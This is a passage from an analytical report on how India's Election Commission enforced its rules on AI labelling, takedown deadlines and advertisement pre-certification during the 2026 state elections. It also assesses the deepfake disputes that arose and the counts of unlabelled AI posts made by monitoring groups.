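Nearly everything in the last column repeats the October advisory, but some of the small differences matter. "Digitally altered" is wider than "AI-altered" and covers a recut video like the 2024 one of Amit Shah, which closes a gap in the October labelling clause. But it also covers almost every campaign poster in the state, because a designer who crops a photograph or brightens a sky has digitally altered it. MeitY had addressed this problem a month earlier by exempting routine edits that do not change the meaning, and Patnaik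 could have used the same exemption.

Patnaik's ban on impersonation is clearer than the Commission's because, in ThePrint's summary, it omits the word "unlawful", which had narrowed the October clause. A party in the state could therefore get into trouble for using a cloned voice that misled voters, even if no one could name a separate offence. But the summary is the news agency's, and Patnaik's exact words would matter in a dispute.

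Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* (2026) also differs from the agency's account. It says that the creator must make a disclosure "if the content misrepresented identity, voice or appearance without consent". That would turn the ban into a labelling duty, and a party could fake a rival's statements as long as it disclosed that it had made the clip. ThePrint's version is much more likely to be right because it matches the October advisory, which treats the maker's name and the use of a person's likeness separately.

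Patnaik's wording made the removal deadline ambiguous. In October the three hours began when content was "noticed or reported", but Patnaik said "detection". If an official's detection counts, the three hours can start before the party knows about the content. For example, if a monitoring team finds a fake on a candidate's account at 9 a.m. and tells the candidate's office at 11, the candidate has one hour left to remove it. Patnaik may have meant detection by the party, but she was speaking as the official whose staff would be looking for such posts.

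Patnaik also avoided the overly broad wording of the October removal clause by limiting removal to misleading or unlawful content, so a properly labelled cartoon could stay up.

Neither newspaper reports a penalty for leaving out a label, and a state official could not have created one by press release. The Commission's October advisory still required parties to put video labels at the top of the screen and keep records of synthetic material, but neither newspaper mentions these requirements.

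The instructions covered only Tamil Nadu, but the same ten per cent standard applied to parties in Assam, Kerala, West Bengal and Puducherry. The only difference was that Tamil Nadu's parties had a recent local statement of the standard, which would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about it.

### Advance approval of advertisements

Patnaik's statement also set out how to get a political advertisement approved. Recognised and unrecognised parties, candidates and any other individual must apply to a media certification committee before advertising on electronic or social media.

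| Applicant | Apply at least | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised parties and candidates | 3 days before broadcast | Within 48 hours |
| Unrecognised parties and other applicants | 7 days before broadcast | Within 48 hours |

An applicant can appeal to a state-level committee and then to the Commission, but neither newspaper gives a deadline for deciding an appeal. If a recognised party applies at the last moment and receives a decision after 48 hours, it has one day left to win an appeal.

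The timetable makes it hard to answer a deepfake with a paid advertisement. In Tamil Nadu the last day for television advertising was 21 April, because the silence period began that evening. If a fake appeared on 16 April, a recognised party could apply for approval the next day and broadcast a rebuttal on the 20th. An unrecognised party applying on the 17th would have to wait until the 24th, the day after the vote. It could still reply in ordinary social media posts, which need no approval, but a small party with few followers would reach few people that way.

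The state's timetable was part of a national procedure. On the evening of Patnaik's statement, News On AIR's *EC issues order to regulate political advertisements across electronic & digital media* (2026) reported a Commission order on advance approval of political advertisements, covering all five elections and the by-elections in six states. According to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026), candidates and individuals apply to a district committee, and parties apply to the committee of the state where they are headquartered. The Chief Electoral Officer heads the state's appeal committee.

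The Election Commission of India's *Political Parties to get advertisements pre-certified by MCMC* (2025) had already announced a similar requirement for the Bihar election, in an order dated 9 October 2025. Puducherry's officer had also told parties on 15 March that no advertisement could run without approval, and said the committees there were operating.

Patnaik announced the labelling standard and the procedure for approving advertisements on the same day but did not connect them. Neither newspaper reports that her Tamil Nadu statement told committees to refuse an advertisement because it lacked an AI label. Approval would be a natural point to check labels, because it is the one stage at which an official sees campaign material before voters do, and measuring a label takes a minute. A committee could return an advertisement whose label covered 4% of the screen and approve it once the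 party had enlarged the label.

Even a committee that did check labels would see only part of a campaign. A party's own posts do not count as advertising, so it can publish an AI video on its Instagram account and needs approval only if it pays Instagram to show the video to more people. Most newspaper advertisements, including those with AI-generated pictures, do not need advance approval either. The Commission's print requirement covers only polling day and the day before, as News On AIR's *Election Commission mandates pre-certification of political advertisements in print media* (2026) reported on 6 April.

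The Commission's March order also required candidates to list their authentic social media accounts in the affidavit they file with their nomination, which could help to enforce the advisory. The three-hour removal rule applies to official accounts, so the list gives officials accounts to watch and makes it harder for a candidate to disown one later. It doesn't help with accounts the candidate leaves out, such as a popular fan page that a relative runs.

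Parties also had to report their spending on internet campaigning, including social media, within 75 days of the end of the elections. That put the deadline around 20 July, weeks after the winners had taken office. News On AIR mentions no separate figure for AI material, so a party could pay a studio for a hundred cloned-voice messages and include the cost in one total.

### The Commission's own AI videos

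The Commission was also hiring creators to make AI-generated voter education videos. *ECI to use AI-generated videos for voter awareness in TN, Puducherry* (2026), an agency report of 11 February, said the Commission would pay approved creators 50,000 rupees per project. The videos had to be politically neutral and in Tamil or English. The Commission aimed them mainly at young voters and planned to show them in cinemas, on television and on social media. They were part of its regular voter education programme, Systematic Voters' Education and Electoral Participation, and the report called the use of AI the first of its kind.

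AI suits this work because a short film about how to vote needs no real event or politician, and a creator can revise it cheaply when a procedure changes. But mistakes matter more in an official video than in most campaign material. In 2026, Puducherry's officer warned that polling staff would no longer accept a voter information slip on its own as proof of identity. A generated scene of a voter showing only the slip could send people to the polling station without the right document, so someone who knows the current procedure has to check every frame.

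The Commission's advisory covers only parties, candidates and their representatives, so it did not require labels on these videos. From 20 February, the IT Rules required a declaration and a label for realistic AI videos on large platforms. This requirement did not apply to cinemas, television, or animation that nobody would mistake for real footage. An official cartoon in a Chennai cinema therefore needed no AI label under either set of rules, while a party showing the same cartoon to win votes would have needed a label covering a tenth of the screen. If the Commission voluntarily labelled its own videos to the same standard, it could give parties an example to follow, including how to fit the label in without hiding the subtitles.

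## March to May 2026: how the rules were enforced

On 19 April 2026, the Election Commission of India published what seem to be its only overall figures on social media enforcement in the five elections. Assam, Kerala and Puducherry had already voted, and Tamil Nadu and the first phase of West Bengal were to vote four days later. Officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts or links since 15 March, but the Commission did not say how many involved AI. It does not appear to have penalised any party for failing to label AI-generated content.

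### The 11,000 posts

State IT Nodal Officers had "identified and acted upon" these posts by removing them, having the police open a case, or issuing a clarification or rebuttal. The officers looked for breaches of the Model Code, threats to law and order, and "false narratives" about the polling process or machinery.

Any of these headings could cover an AI fake, but they could also cover a typed rumour that a polling station had moved. After the vote, on 12 May, Kolkata Police arrested Garga Chatterjee, the founder of a Bengali rights organisation, over posts that questioned the voting machines. A District Election Officer had complained about him, and police said he had ignored two summonses, according to SabrangIndia's *‘Bangla Pokkho’ founder Garga Chatterjee arrested over alleged EVM misinformation* (2026). A post like his would count as a false narrative whether or not it was made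 with AI.

The total is not a count of removals either, because it includes rebuttals, which can leave the original post online. Since the Commission counted posts and links, fifty copies of one video could add fifty to the total. Newspapers ignored these distinctions almost immediately. Telangana Today's *11,000 posts removed as ECI flags AI-generated election content* (2026) presented every action as a removal in its headline and associated the figure with AI. The Commission made the mistake about AI more likely by setting out its AI labelling rules two paragraphs before the figure.

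Official rebuttals could be confusing too. On 30 April the central government's press office responded to a video that supposedly showed the Indian Army attacking civilians during the West Bengal election. News On AIR's *Govt debunks claim on Indian Army assaulting civilians* (2026) reported that the office called the video both AI-generated and an old video from Bangladesh. The claim about West Bengal was false under either description, but a voter would have learned little from the rebuttal about how to recognise an AI fake.

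The Commission does not seem to have published a final total after the last votes. The best state figures come from Kerala, where officials had removed 320 posts from Facebook, 40 from X and 59 from Instagram by 27 March, and had sent notices to about 500 accounts, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Defamatory video targeting Prime Minister Narendra Modi and CEC* (2026). The newspaper described all 419 removed posts as "against the Election Commission". If so, Kerala's early enforcement protected the Commission's reputation far more visibly than it protected candidates from deepfakes.

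The Commission also reported that citizens had filed 323,099 complaints through cVIGIL by 19 April, and that officials had resolved 310,393 of them within the app's 100-minute target (96.07%, although the press note gives 96.01%). The complaints covered breaches of every kind, including the illegal banners and cash gifts for which the app works best, so the figures do not show how quickly anyone dealt with deepfakes. The Commission did not explain what "resolved" meant, and the total may include complaints that officials looked at and dismissed.

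### Three versions of the three-hour deadline

The Commission and the government both set three-hour deadlines, but for different duties. A party must remove offending content from its own accounts within three hours of it being "noticed or reported", according to the October 2025 advisory quoted by Deccan Herald. *India Cuts Social Media Content Removal Deadline* (Pandey, 2026) says the IT Rules give a platform three hours from a "valid government or court notice". In April the Commission described a third arrangement, in which the time starts when anyone brings content to a platform's attention.

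| Source of the duty | When the three hours start | Who must act | What follows a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's October 2025 advisory | When someone notices or reports content on an official party handle | The party | A reprimand or, in theory, suspension of the party's recognition |
| IT Rules, as amended in February 2026 | When the platform receives a court order or an authorised official's notice | The platform | Possible loss of safe harbour |
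| Commission's press note of 19 April 2026 | When someone brings content to a platform's notice | Not stated, but presumably the platform | Nothing specified |

Suppose a party posts a fake on its official Instagram account and a rival reports it to both the party and Instagram. The party has three hours to delete it. Instagram's three-hour deadline under the IT Rules has not started, because no official or court has contacted it. If an official sends a valid notice the following morning, Instagram's three hours start then, when the party is well past its own deadline.

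The April wording adds little that anyone could enforce. It requires that misleading or unlawful AI content "shall be acted upon", which could mean removing a video, labelling it or passing it to a reviewer.

### Kerala: a letter, a video and an interview

The best-documented use of the platform deadline was in Kerala, in a dispute that began with a genuine document. On 23 March a 2019 letter from the Commission, bearing the seal of the BJP's Kerala unit, spread online. It explained how candidates must publicise their criminal records. The Commission said the BJP had enclosed a photocopy bearing the party's seal when asking about the rules, and that staff had sent this copy to the other parties without noticing the seal. It called this a "purely clerical error" and withdrew the document, as Scroll's *Kerala Police orders social media platforms to remove posts carrying EC letter* (2026) reported.

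The next day Kerala Police, who answered to the Commission during the campaign, told platforms to remove posts about the letter, including posts by journalists and opposition politicians. South First's *Shooting the messenger* (2026) published a copy of the notice, which cited rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, the source of the three-hour deadline. Police wrote that the post in question "blatantly insults" the Commission and undermines communal harmony. They also said platforms would be liable for abetment if they failed to remove the posts. Instagram blocked one of Scroll's posts in India.

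The police had some case against posts claiming that the seal proved BJP control of the Commission, since a copying mistake doesn't prove that, but hardly any against news reports that the Commission had sent out a letter with a BJP seal on it, which were accurate. Kerala's Chief Electoral Officer, Rathan Kelkar, told reporters that the police had "the right to act" but that he did not know about this notice or the reason for it. The police said in a statement, quoted in Rediff's *'BJP seal' on affidavit* (2026), that they had acted within the law and under the Model Code to stop misinformation, defamation and threats to public order.

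On 25 March an X user posted a 77-second AI-generated video of Modi and Gyanesh Kumar that referred to the affair. It was posted at 12.50 p.m., according to Kerala Kaumudi. On the Commission's instructions, police told X to remove the video within three hours. X left it up, and late that night the police registered a case with the user as first accused and the company as second. The police said the video could mislead the public and damage the credibility of constitutional institutions, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala Police register case over AI-generated video targeting PM, ECI* (2026).

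The charges included forgery, identity theft, statements conducing to public mischief and attempting to influence an election. According to The Wire, the FIR alleged that the user had posted the video, which concerned a misplaced seal, with the "intention of causing riots in society". None of the reported charges depended on whether the video carried an AI label.

The police also went further than the IT Rules, under which a platform that ignores a valid notice risks losing its safe harbour. They named X as an accused within about eleven hours of the post. A court would first have to find that the notice was valid, including that the officer who sent it had the necessary rank and authorisation. X had not responded publicly when The Wire reported the case, and the video was still online on the evening of 26 March. No later ruling or formal charge seems to be public.

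Kerala Chief Minister Pinarayi Vijayan, whose party had helped publicise the letter, objected that "not allowing criticism is not right in a democratic system". He said the police were no longer under his control and had acted on the Commission's direction.

The same week, Meta blocked an interview with Kerala's opposition leader, V.D. Satheesan, after another police notice. Kelkar said in South First's *‘Accidental’ takedown, lingering questions* (2026) that police had asked Meta only to remove abusive comments under the video. He and the police then asked the company to restore the interview. His explanation is plausible, and it illustrates a risk of the three-hour deadline. A rushed platform may find it easier to block an entire post than to work out which part an official objects to.

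### Two videos from before the Model Code

Two of the most prominent AI videos of the 2026 elections appeared before the Model Code applied. On 7 February the BJP's Assam unit posted an AI-generated video in which Chief Minister Himanta Biswa Sarma aims a rifle and fires at two men, one in a skullcap and the other bearded. The words "point blank shot" accompanied the video. The unit had deleted it by the next day, when Congress spokesperson Supriya Shrinate wrote in a post collected by Alt News (2026) that deletion was not enough.

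Complainants went to the police in two states. On 11 February Sarma said that police in Guwahati, Assam's largest city, had registered a case after Congress leaders complained, and that a BJP worker had also filed a complaint (The Assam Tribune, *Guwahati police register case over deleted BJP ‘point-blank shot’ video*). The next day police in Bengaluru, in the southern state of Karnataka, opened a case against the convenor and co-convenor of the Assam BJP's social media team (Scroll, *Bengaluru*). On 16 February the Supreme Court declined to hear petitions for action against Sarma and said that the relevant High Court could examine the issues (Saxena, 2026, *‘Court Becomes A Political Battleground…’, SC Declines To Hear Pleas*).

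The Commission had little part in this. The amended IT Rules came into force thirteen days after the post, and the Model Code five weeks after it. The labelling clause in the October advisory arguably applied, but the Commission does not seem to have relied on it. A label would not have addressed the critics' objection, which was that a Chief Minister's own party had shown him shooting Muslims. Few of them can have worried that viewers would think he had really done it.

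The Tamil Nadu video was much gentler. In September 2025 the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), the film star Vijay's new party, released an AI-generated video of C.N. Annadurai, who founded the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) and died in 1969. In it he criticises the DMK, which governed the state at the time of the release, and says that the young people who brought him victory in 1967 will do the same for Vijay in 2026. NDTV (2025) reported that a DMK spokesperson, A. Saravanan, called the video a deepfake and a "cheap tactic".

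The DMK was in a weak position to object to an AI video of a dead man, because an AI avatar of its own former leader Karunanidhi had appeared at events in 2024. Still, the video showed the man endorsing a party he had never heard of. At the time, the January 2025 advisory asked parties to label such material, but the ten per cent standard was still a month away and the Model Code six months away. The dispute seems to have gone no further than an exchange of insults.

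### Complaints during the campaign

Kunki Chowdhury, a candidate in Guwahati for the Assam Jatiya Parishad, a regional party, had less time. On 4 April, five days before the vote, she complained to police about fabricated videos. India Today NE's *AJP candidate Kunki Chowdhury flags deepfake video, plans to file FIR* describes one in which a person resembling her discusses eating beef, which many Hindus avoid for religious reasons. When the fake appeared, voters had already heard a related accusation from the Chief Minister. Two days before Chowdhury's complaint, Sarma had claimed that Chowdhury's mother had shared posts about beef, according to ThePrint's *Assam polls* (2026).

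Chowdhury told police that unidentified people had spread the videos through several accounts (The Assam Tribune's *AJP’s Kunki files deepfake complaint; gets backing from FM Sitharaman’s spouse*). The party deadline didn't help her because she could not point to an official account. She could still ask platforms to act within two hours because the videos impersonated her, or persuade an official to send a notice with a three-hour deadline, but she would have to find each copy first. Police do not appear to have announced who made the videos.

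In Tamil Nadu, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) complained on 3 April about an AI video in which a devotee prays to the Hindu god Murugan and a voice resembling the god's tells voters to support the lotus, the BJP's symbol. The Communists argued that the video appealed for votes on religious grounds, according to DT Next's *CPM flags poll code violations, seeks action on AI video, IPS posting* (2026). An "AI-Generated" label would not have answered that objection, so if an official BJP account had posted the video, the party would have had to label it and also defend the religious appeal.

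The most thorough attempt to use the AI rules came from West Bengal. The Trinamool Congress, the party of Chief Minister Mamata Banerjee, complained about an AI-generated video that it said the BJP was circulating on Instagram and Facebook. In the party's description, Banerjee helps Muslim families to enter the state illegally, Hindu families lose their homes, and a voice finally warns viewers to "mend their ways". Millennium Post's *TMC accuses BJP of circulating ‘deepfake’ video targeting Mamata* (2026) reported that the complaint cited:

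- the October advisory's disclosure rules
- the March order on advance approval of political advertisements
- three provisions on corrupt practices in the Representation of the People Act
- criminal provisions on defamation, enmity between communities and public mischief

The party also accused the BJP of leaving the video up after someone had flagged it. It wanted notices issued requiring the BJP to explain itself, police cases filed, the video removed, and its cost added to the BJP's election accounts. The claim about advance approval would succeed only if the BJP had paid to promote the video. The label claim was much simpler, since an official could have settled it by looking at the video, provided that an official BJP account had posted it.

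On 16 April the BJP made a similar complaint about Trinamool's AI videos of Modi and Shah and also wanted the Commission to order their removal, according to Udaya News' *BJP moves EC against Trinamool over AI-generated posts targeting PM Modi*. The Commission does not seem to have announced a decision on either complaint.

Twelve days later, on the eve of West Bengal's final day of voting, the BJP leader Agnimitra Paul shared a video that seemed to show the state's education minister, Bratya Basu, accepting bundles of cash. The silence period had already begun. Alt News (2026) found signs of AI generation in the video, including a moment when Basu's mouth warps as he speaks on the phone. Paul posted it from her own account, and the October advisory's three-hour deadline covers only "official party handles", so read literally, the deadline did not require anyone to take the video down. A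 fact-check published after the vote could not help Basu on polling day.

Accusations of fakery also went the other way. A complaint to Delhi police accused Trinamool MP Mahua Moitra over a video of Ajay Pal Sharma, a police officer serving as an election observer. India TV (2026) reported that the complainant called it a "fake AI-generated video" but also said only that AI "may have been used". Someone would have had to establish whether the video was synthetic before officials could apply any AI rule to it.

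### No known penalty for a missing label

The Commission did not publicly penalise a party for failing to label its AI content in any of these cases, and it does not appear to have done so elsewhere in the five elections. It had many opportunities, since one monitoring report, described by BOOM (2026), counted at least 432 posts about Assam that were probably AI-generated. The Commission may have privately asked parties to add labels, but such requests would not have deterred other parties that didn't know about them.

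In an April press note, the Commission reminded parties to use one of the approved labels and to name the "originating entity", a requirement it had left out of its March labelling paragraph. It again omitted the ten per cent standard, and it named no party that had broken the rules.

The Commission could act quickly when it wanted to. In the week that Tamil Nadu voted, it sent a notice to the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, over derogatory remarks about Modi at a press conference in Chennai, about which the BJP had complained. The notice gave him 24 hours to explain himself, according to News On AIR's *ECI issues show cause notice to Congress President Mallikarjun Kharge* (2026). When a party has openly posted an obvious AI video, officials need only check for a label, which takes less effort than judging whether a remark was derogatory. Suspected deepfakes are harder to deal with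 because they may take days to analyse, whereas a spoken insult by a party president is easy to attribute.

A candidate can take a rival to court after the result. On 9 September the Kerala High Court ordered Meta and Google to preserve campaign posts and videos in an election petition alleging corrupt practices by N.K. Akbar, a member of the state assembly. The posts contained allegations against his opponent, C.H. Rasheed, and the petition claims that Akbar had consented to them (Jennath (2026), in *Kerala High Court Directs Meta, Google To Preserve Social Media Data*). The reported dispute does not concern AI, but the same kind of order could preserve evidence about a deepfake. This order came four months after the count, by which time posts could already have been deleted.

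### The charge of partisanship

Critics say the Commission acts readily against the opposition and people who criticise it, but slowly or never against the BJP. Waghre made this argument before the 2026 campaigns began, citing animated BJP videos from the 2024 general election. He called the videos blatantly Islamophobic and found no evidence that the Commission had tried to stop them. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote to the Commission in June 2024 about its silence on the repeated targeting of religious minorities. The Maharashtra audio clips later that year fit the same pattern.

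Waghre also describes a loss of transparency. In December 2024, days after a High Court ordered the Commission to hand over polling footage, the central government consulted the Commission and changed the rules so that it could refuse to release such footage. In June 2025 the Commission told officials to destroy these recordings within 45 days of an election. These changes, though unrelated to AI, help explain why opposition parties were unwilling to assume good faith when the Commission published a total without a breakdown.

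The Kerala notices are the strongest new evidence. The Wire reported that the Commission said it had told police to take down misleading news about the letter, so it cannot blame the entire operation on overzealous local officers. The Commission had made an embarrassing mistake and was using its control of the police to remove discussion of it, including accurate reporting. The Kharge notice adds to the impression of bias because the complaint about the BJP's video of Banerjee went unanswered.

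The evidence is weaker on whether the Commission treated the parties' AI videos differently. The BJP's complaint about Trinamool's videos has no known result either, which suggests general inaction as much as favouritism. The blocked interview with Satheesan may well have been Meta's error. Police in BJP-governed Assam did open a case over the shooting video, although the Commission was not directing them at the time. A fair comparison would need a list of complaints by party and the action taken on each, which the Commission has not published.

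Gyanesh Kumar's answer to such criticism is that the Commission follows the law. "Each and every action of the Commission is based on the Constitution," he told its media officers on 3 July (*CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation*, 2026). Five days later, he told another training conference that electoral laws and written instructions also guided the Commission, and that it worked transparently (Prokerala, *Every action of ECI is based on the Constitution and electoral laws*, 2026). He was speaking generally, not responding to a particular case.

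Kumar's argument answers the claim that the Commission lacks authority, but an official with authority can still use it mainly against one side. The October advisory is one of the written instructions he mentioned, which makes the lack of any public action under its labelling clause harder to explain. Kumar also cited the record turnout in the spring elections as a sign of public trust, but this is weak evidence because people who distrust the authorities may also vote in large numbers. Turnout is also a percentage of the names on the electoral roll, so removing names raises it even if no more people vote.

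## What independent monitors counted

The Commission published no figures on labelling in the 2026 elections, so the evidence comes from journalists and a human rights group. They found very few labels on the AI content they examined, even on official party accounts. But none of them sampled campaign posts at random, and nobody seems to have published a compliance rate for the five elections.

### Official party accounts

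The investigative journalism group Bellingcat came closest to measuring a compliance rate in *How India’s Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*, published in March. It examined every photo or video with a political message that four party branches in Assam and West Bengal posted on their official Facebook, Instagram and X accounts in December 2025. It counted each one once, even if it appeared on several platforms.

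| Party branch | Posts examined | Posts with obvious AI imagery | AI share | AI posts with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BJP, Assam | 202 | 28 | 13.9% | 0 |
| Congress, Assam | 194 | 41 | 21.1% | 5 |
| BJP, West Bengal | 297 | 14 | 4.7% | 0 |
| Trinamool Congress, West Bengal | 357 | 15 | 4.2% | 0 |
| Total | 1,050 | 98 | 9.3% | 5 |

About 5% of the AI posts Bellingcat found had a disclaimer reading "AI-generated". The true figure is probably lower, because Bellingcat counted only posts with obvious signs of AI, such as unnaturally smooth textures or several people with the same face. The posts it missed were probably mostly unlabelled, since a polished AI image can pass for a photograph unless a label identifies it.

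The figure describes the parties' habits before the campaign, when they could still argue that the October advisory did not yet apply.

Bellingcat asked all the parties for comment. Rupam Goswami, a spokesperson for the Assam BJP, did not directly answer questions about its general use of AI, but said it had posted no AI-generated photos of the Congress leader Gaurav Gogoi. "BJP does not stoop so low," he said. However, Bellingcat had published an AI-generated image from the branch that showed Gogoi with a skullcap, a beard and a Quran, alongside the ordinary photograph it was based on. Aman Wadud of the Congress said that some of his party's videos were obviously AI and that it did not intend to mislead anyone. The advisory requires a label even on obvious AI content. Trinamool and the West Bengal BJP did not reply.

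Bellingcat focused mainly on hate speech. It judged that 194 of the BJP's 499 posts met the United Nations' definition, and 31 of those used obvious AI imagery. Full compliance with the labelling rule would not have affected the other 163. Joyojeet Pal, a professor at the University of Michigan and one of Daepp's co-authors, told Bellingcat that Indian politicians had largely stopped caring whether AI visuals looked real. In his view, what matters to voters is whether they already believe the story.

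The Quint's fact-checking team searched by keyword for material from the campaign period, January to April 2026, and found 19 AI-generated videos about the elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Neither the people who posted the videos nor the platforms had labelled any of them, although the IT Rules had required large platforms to label realistic synthetic content since 20 February.

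The team sorted the videos into four groups: attacks on leaders and parties, propaganda, voter outreach and welfare messages, and miscellaneous content, including memes. One Instagram page showed Rahul Gandhi on an aircraft, supposedly going abroad to conspire against India. The memes included a dance-off between Himanta Biswa Sarma and a rival politician, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin competing in the Kerala election.

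Official accounts of the BJP, the Congress and the DMK had posted several of the videos, and some of these were ordinary promotion. The Assam BJP celebrated UNESCO's recognition of a royal burial site, while the Congress and the DMK presented their manifestos. The Quint found no apparent misinformation in the manifesto videos. A party has little to lose by labelling promotional videos like these as AI-generated, so the missing labels look more like indifference than deceit. One would expect such indifference when the Commission has penalised nobody for leaving labels off.

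The Quint's count proves that major parties broke the labelling rule, but not how often, and it doesn't mean that compliance was zero. The Quint describes the 19 as unlabelled AI visuals that it traced, so it might have left labelled videos off the list. The team also found only what its keywords brought up.

The picture for paid advertising is slightly more mixed. For *Assam Polls Ad Spend*, Rizwan (2026) used Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements, to examine Facebook spending from 8 March to 6 April. The Assam BJP's page spent nearly 30 million rupees and the Congress's page more than 8.9 million. Smaller pages with no declared party link also bought political advertisements. They posed as local news outlets, fan clubs or meme pages, and each typically spent tens of thousands of rupees in the month.

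Many of the AI advertisements lacked labels, including some with hateful images of minorities, but several Congress-leaning pages did label AI videos attacking Sarma. Rizwan does not give the number of labelled and unlabelled advertisements, so the size of the difference between the two sides is unclear. The labelled videos do show that a small page with a modest budget could label an attack video.

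### The two studies of Assam

The largest counts come from Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a group in The Hague formerly called The London Story. The group, which describes itself as diaspora-led, campaigns against grave human rights abuses and focuses on hate speech and disinformation, especially in India. It published two reports on the Assam election, both very critical of the BJP.

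The earlier report covered about three months before the vote. According to The Quint's *Assam Polls See Spike in AI Hate Content*, DAHRD analysed 8,635 posts from X, Facebook and Instagram after removing duplicates. It identified 158 as AI-generated, which together had nearly 1.4 million views, an average of about 8,900 each. Gogoi was the most frequent target, with 31 videos and images. Some came from official accounts, including an AI video of Gogoi meeting the head of Pakistan's army, which the Assam BJP posted on 7 January.

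DAHRD released the later report on 7 April, two days before Assam voted. It covered 2,462 posts from 273 accounts between November 2025 and early April 2026, according to The Observer Post's *Industrial-Scale AI Disinformation Targets Assam Muslims Ahead of Polls, DAHRD Warns* (2026). The group classed 432 posts on Facebook and Instagram as AI-generated and put their total views at 45.4 million. It called the campaign the "first industrialised AI disinformation operation" in an Indian state election.

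DAHRD classified the posts using a checklist of 13 signals that suggest AI use, according to The Federal's *Assam election saw industrial-scale AI disinformation campaign* (2026). The 432 posts are those DAHRD rated "Very Likely" or "Likely" to be AI. Many of them have visible flaws, including poor lip-sync, overly smooth faces and inconsistent lighting (Rizwan, *The Reel Election*, 2026).

A checklist costs little, is easy to explain, and probably works well on crude material. But news reports on the study give no error rate for it. To find one, DAHRD would have to apply the rubric to posts whose origin it already knew and count the mistakes. Without that, nobody can say how many of the 432 posts were ordinary edited videos, or how many convincing fakes DAHRD missed. Some outlets also dropped the qualification. Counterview's *Report on AI-weaponised disinformation and institutional failure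 in the 2026 Assam election* (2026) called all 432 posts "confirmed".

The choice of accounts matters even more. Rizwan describes the 273 accounts as a "six-tier" network, with pages linked to the BJP and Sarma at the top, supporters' pages that repackaged their material, and anonymous accounts that produced AI videos in bulk. DAHRD was documenting a particular campaign, so it made sense to follow the accounts that seemed to be running it. But figures from those accounts cannot show how much AI content an ordinary voter in Assam saw, or whether the BJP used more of it than the Congress did.

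DAHRD's two reports covered the same election and overlapping periods, but AI posts made up 1.8% of the total in the earlier report and about 17.5% in the later one. The difference shows how much the share depends on how posts are selected. The 17.5% is also rough, because the total includes posts from X while the AI count covers only Facebook and Instagram. Neither percentage is an estimate of how common AI content was in Assam.

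The same videos appeared on several of the accounts within hours, which is DAHRD's evidence that the accounts worked together. Central direction would produce that pattern, but so would supporters copying a popular video. The pattern is reasonable grounds for an investigation, and only the platforms or the police could obtain the payment and login records needed to establish whether the accounts were coordinated.

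News coverage of the later report included no reply from the BJP, Sarma or the owners of the anonymous accounts. Sarma had already defended one of the videos the report criticises, which showed him shooting at two Muslim men. In an interview on 12 March, he said the video "was correct" but should have identified the men as Bangladeshis, according to Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief*.

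### One account with 40 million views

One Instagram account, Politooons, drew 40.2 million of the 45.4 million views, or about 88%. It published polished AI videos in Assamese and Hindi that supported the BJP's campaign themes and presented Sarma as a strong leader.

| | AI posts | Views | Average views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politooons | 102 | 40.2 million | about 394,000 |
| All other accounts | 330 | 5.2 million | about 16,000 |
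| Total | 432 | 45.4 million | about 105,000 |

Without Politooons, the supposedly industrial operation looks fairly modest. An average of 16,000 views is small in a state with 25 million electors, and that figure can include repeat views and views from outside Assam.

DAHRD suggested a much larger reach. It added up the followers of all 273 accounts to get 407 million, so at 1% engagement a single post could reach four million people. But that total counts someone who follows ten of the accounts ten times, and a post on one account does not automatically go to followers of the other 272. Even the average Politooons video had only about a tenth of the views this calculation would predict.

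The Commission's advisory applies to parties, candidates and their representatives. DAHRD calls Politooons a coordinated content operation rather than an individual creator, but nobody has publicly shown that the BJP ran or paid for it. If the account was independent, the advisory did not require it to label anything. In that case, even if the parties had labelled every AI post on their own accounts, at least 88% of the views in DAHRD's data would still have been of unlabelled videos.

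If the BJP commissioned the videos, the labelling clause arguably covered them, but the Commission would have had to prove the connection. It would have been simpler to press Instagram, which had its own labelling duty from 20 February. One account is much easier to watch than 273, so a monitoring team that started with Politooons could have quickly covered most of the audience in this dataset.

The timing would have limited both approaches. The Federal reports that the network published 70 AI posts in January, 58 in February and 18 in March, and that it had established its main story before the Model Code took effect on 15 March. If so, most of the material appeared before the Commission's monitoring for the election began.

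However, those monthly figures add up to only 146. The other 286 posts would have to date from November, December or early April, which does not fit well with a campaign that supposedly peaked in January. The monthly figures may instead come from a smaller dataset, since 146 is close to the earlier report's 158.

The figures for likes are also inconsistent. News reports put the total for all 432 posts at more than 100,000, but Rizwan gives 4.57 million for Politooons alone. The larger figure is more plausible for an account with 40.2 million views.

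The labelling figures are harder to reconcile. Scroll reports that none of the AI posts had a label. Rizwan writes that most had none, but counts 64 unlabelled posts on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, which is 172 of the 432 posts, or 40%. Either the other 260 had labels, which nobody suggests, or DAHRD checked only some of the posts for labels. The study is strong evidence that labels were rare, but it does not provide a usable rate.

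DAHRD also counted 119 breaches of the Model Code, 84 of which it considered serious and 15 of which came from Sarma's personal account. It found that the Commission had acted on none of them. These counts reflect an advocacy group's legal judgments, and posts from before 15 March could not have breached the Code because it was not yet in force. Even so, the Commission did not visibly respond to the later posts, which is consistent with its record on complaints from parties.

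### What fact-checkers' totals add

BOOM's fact-checks suggest that AI fakes became much more common after the 2024 general election. In *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, Chowdhury (2026) counted 219 AI cases among the site's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025 (20.5%), up from 108 (8.35%) in 2024. Of the 219 cases, 78 were what BOOM calls "AI slop", mass-produced filler such as celebrities at a religious festival or tigers attacking people. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of which appeared after the military conflict with Pakistan in May 2025.

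AI made up a smaller share of election fact-checks. BOOM published 77 fact-checks about the 2025 Bihar election, and nine of them, about 12%, concerned deepfakes of political leaders. In its sample from the 2024 general election, 12 of 258 fact-checks, or under 5%, involved AI of any kind. The rise is probably real, but both figures depend on which posts BOOM's staff chose to check. They also leave out the content that most clearly tests the labelling rule, such as honest AI-generated manifesto videos, which fact-checkers have no reason to examine.

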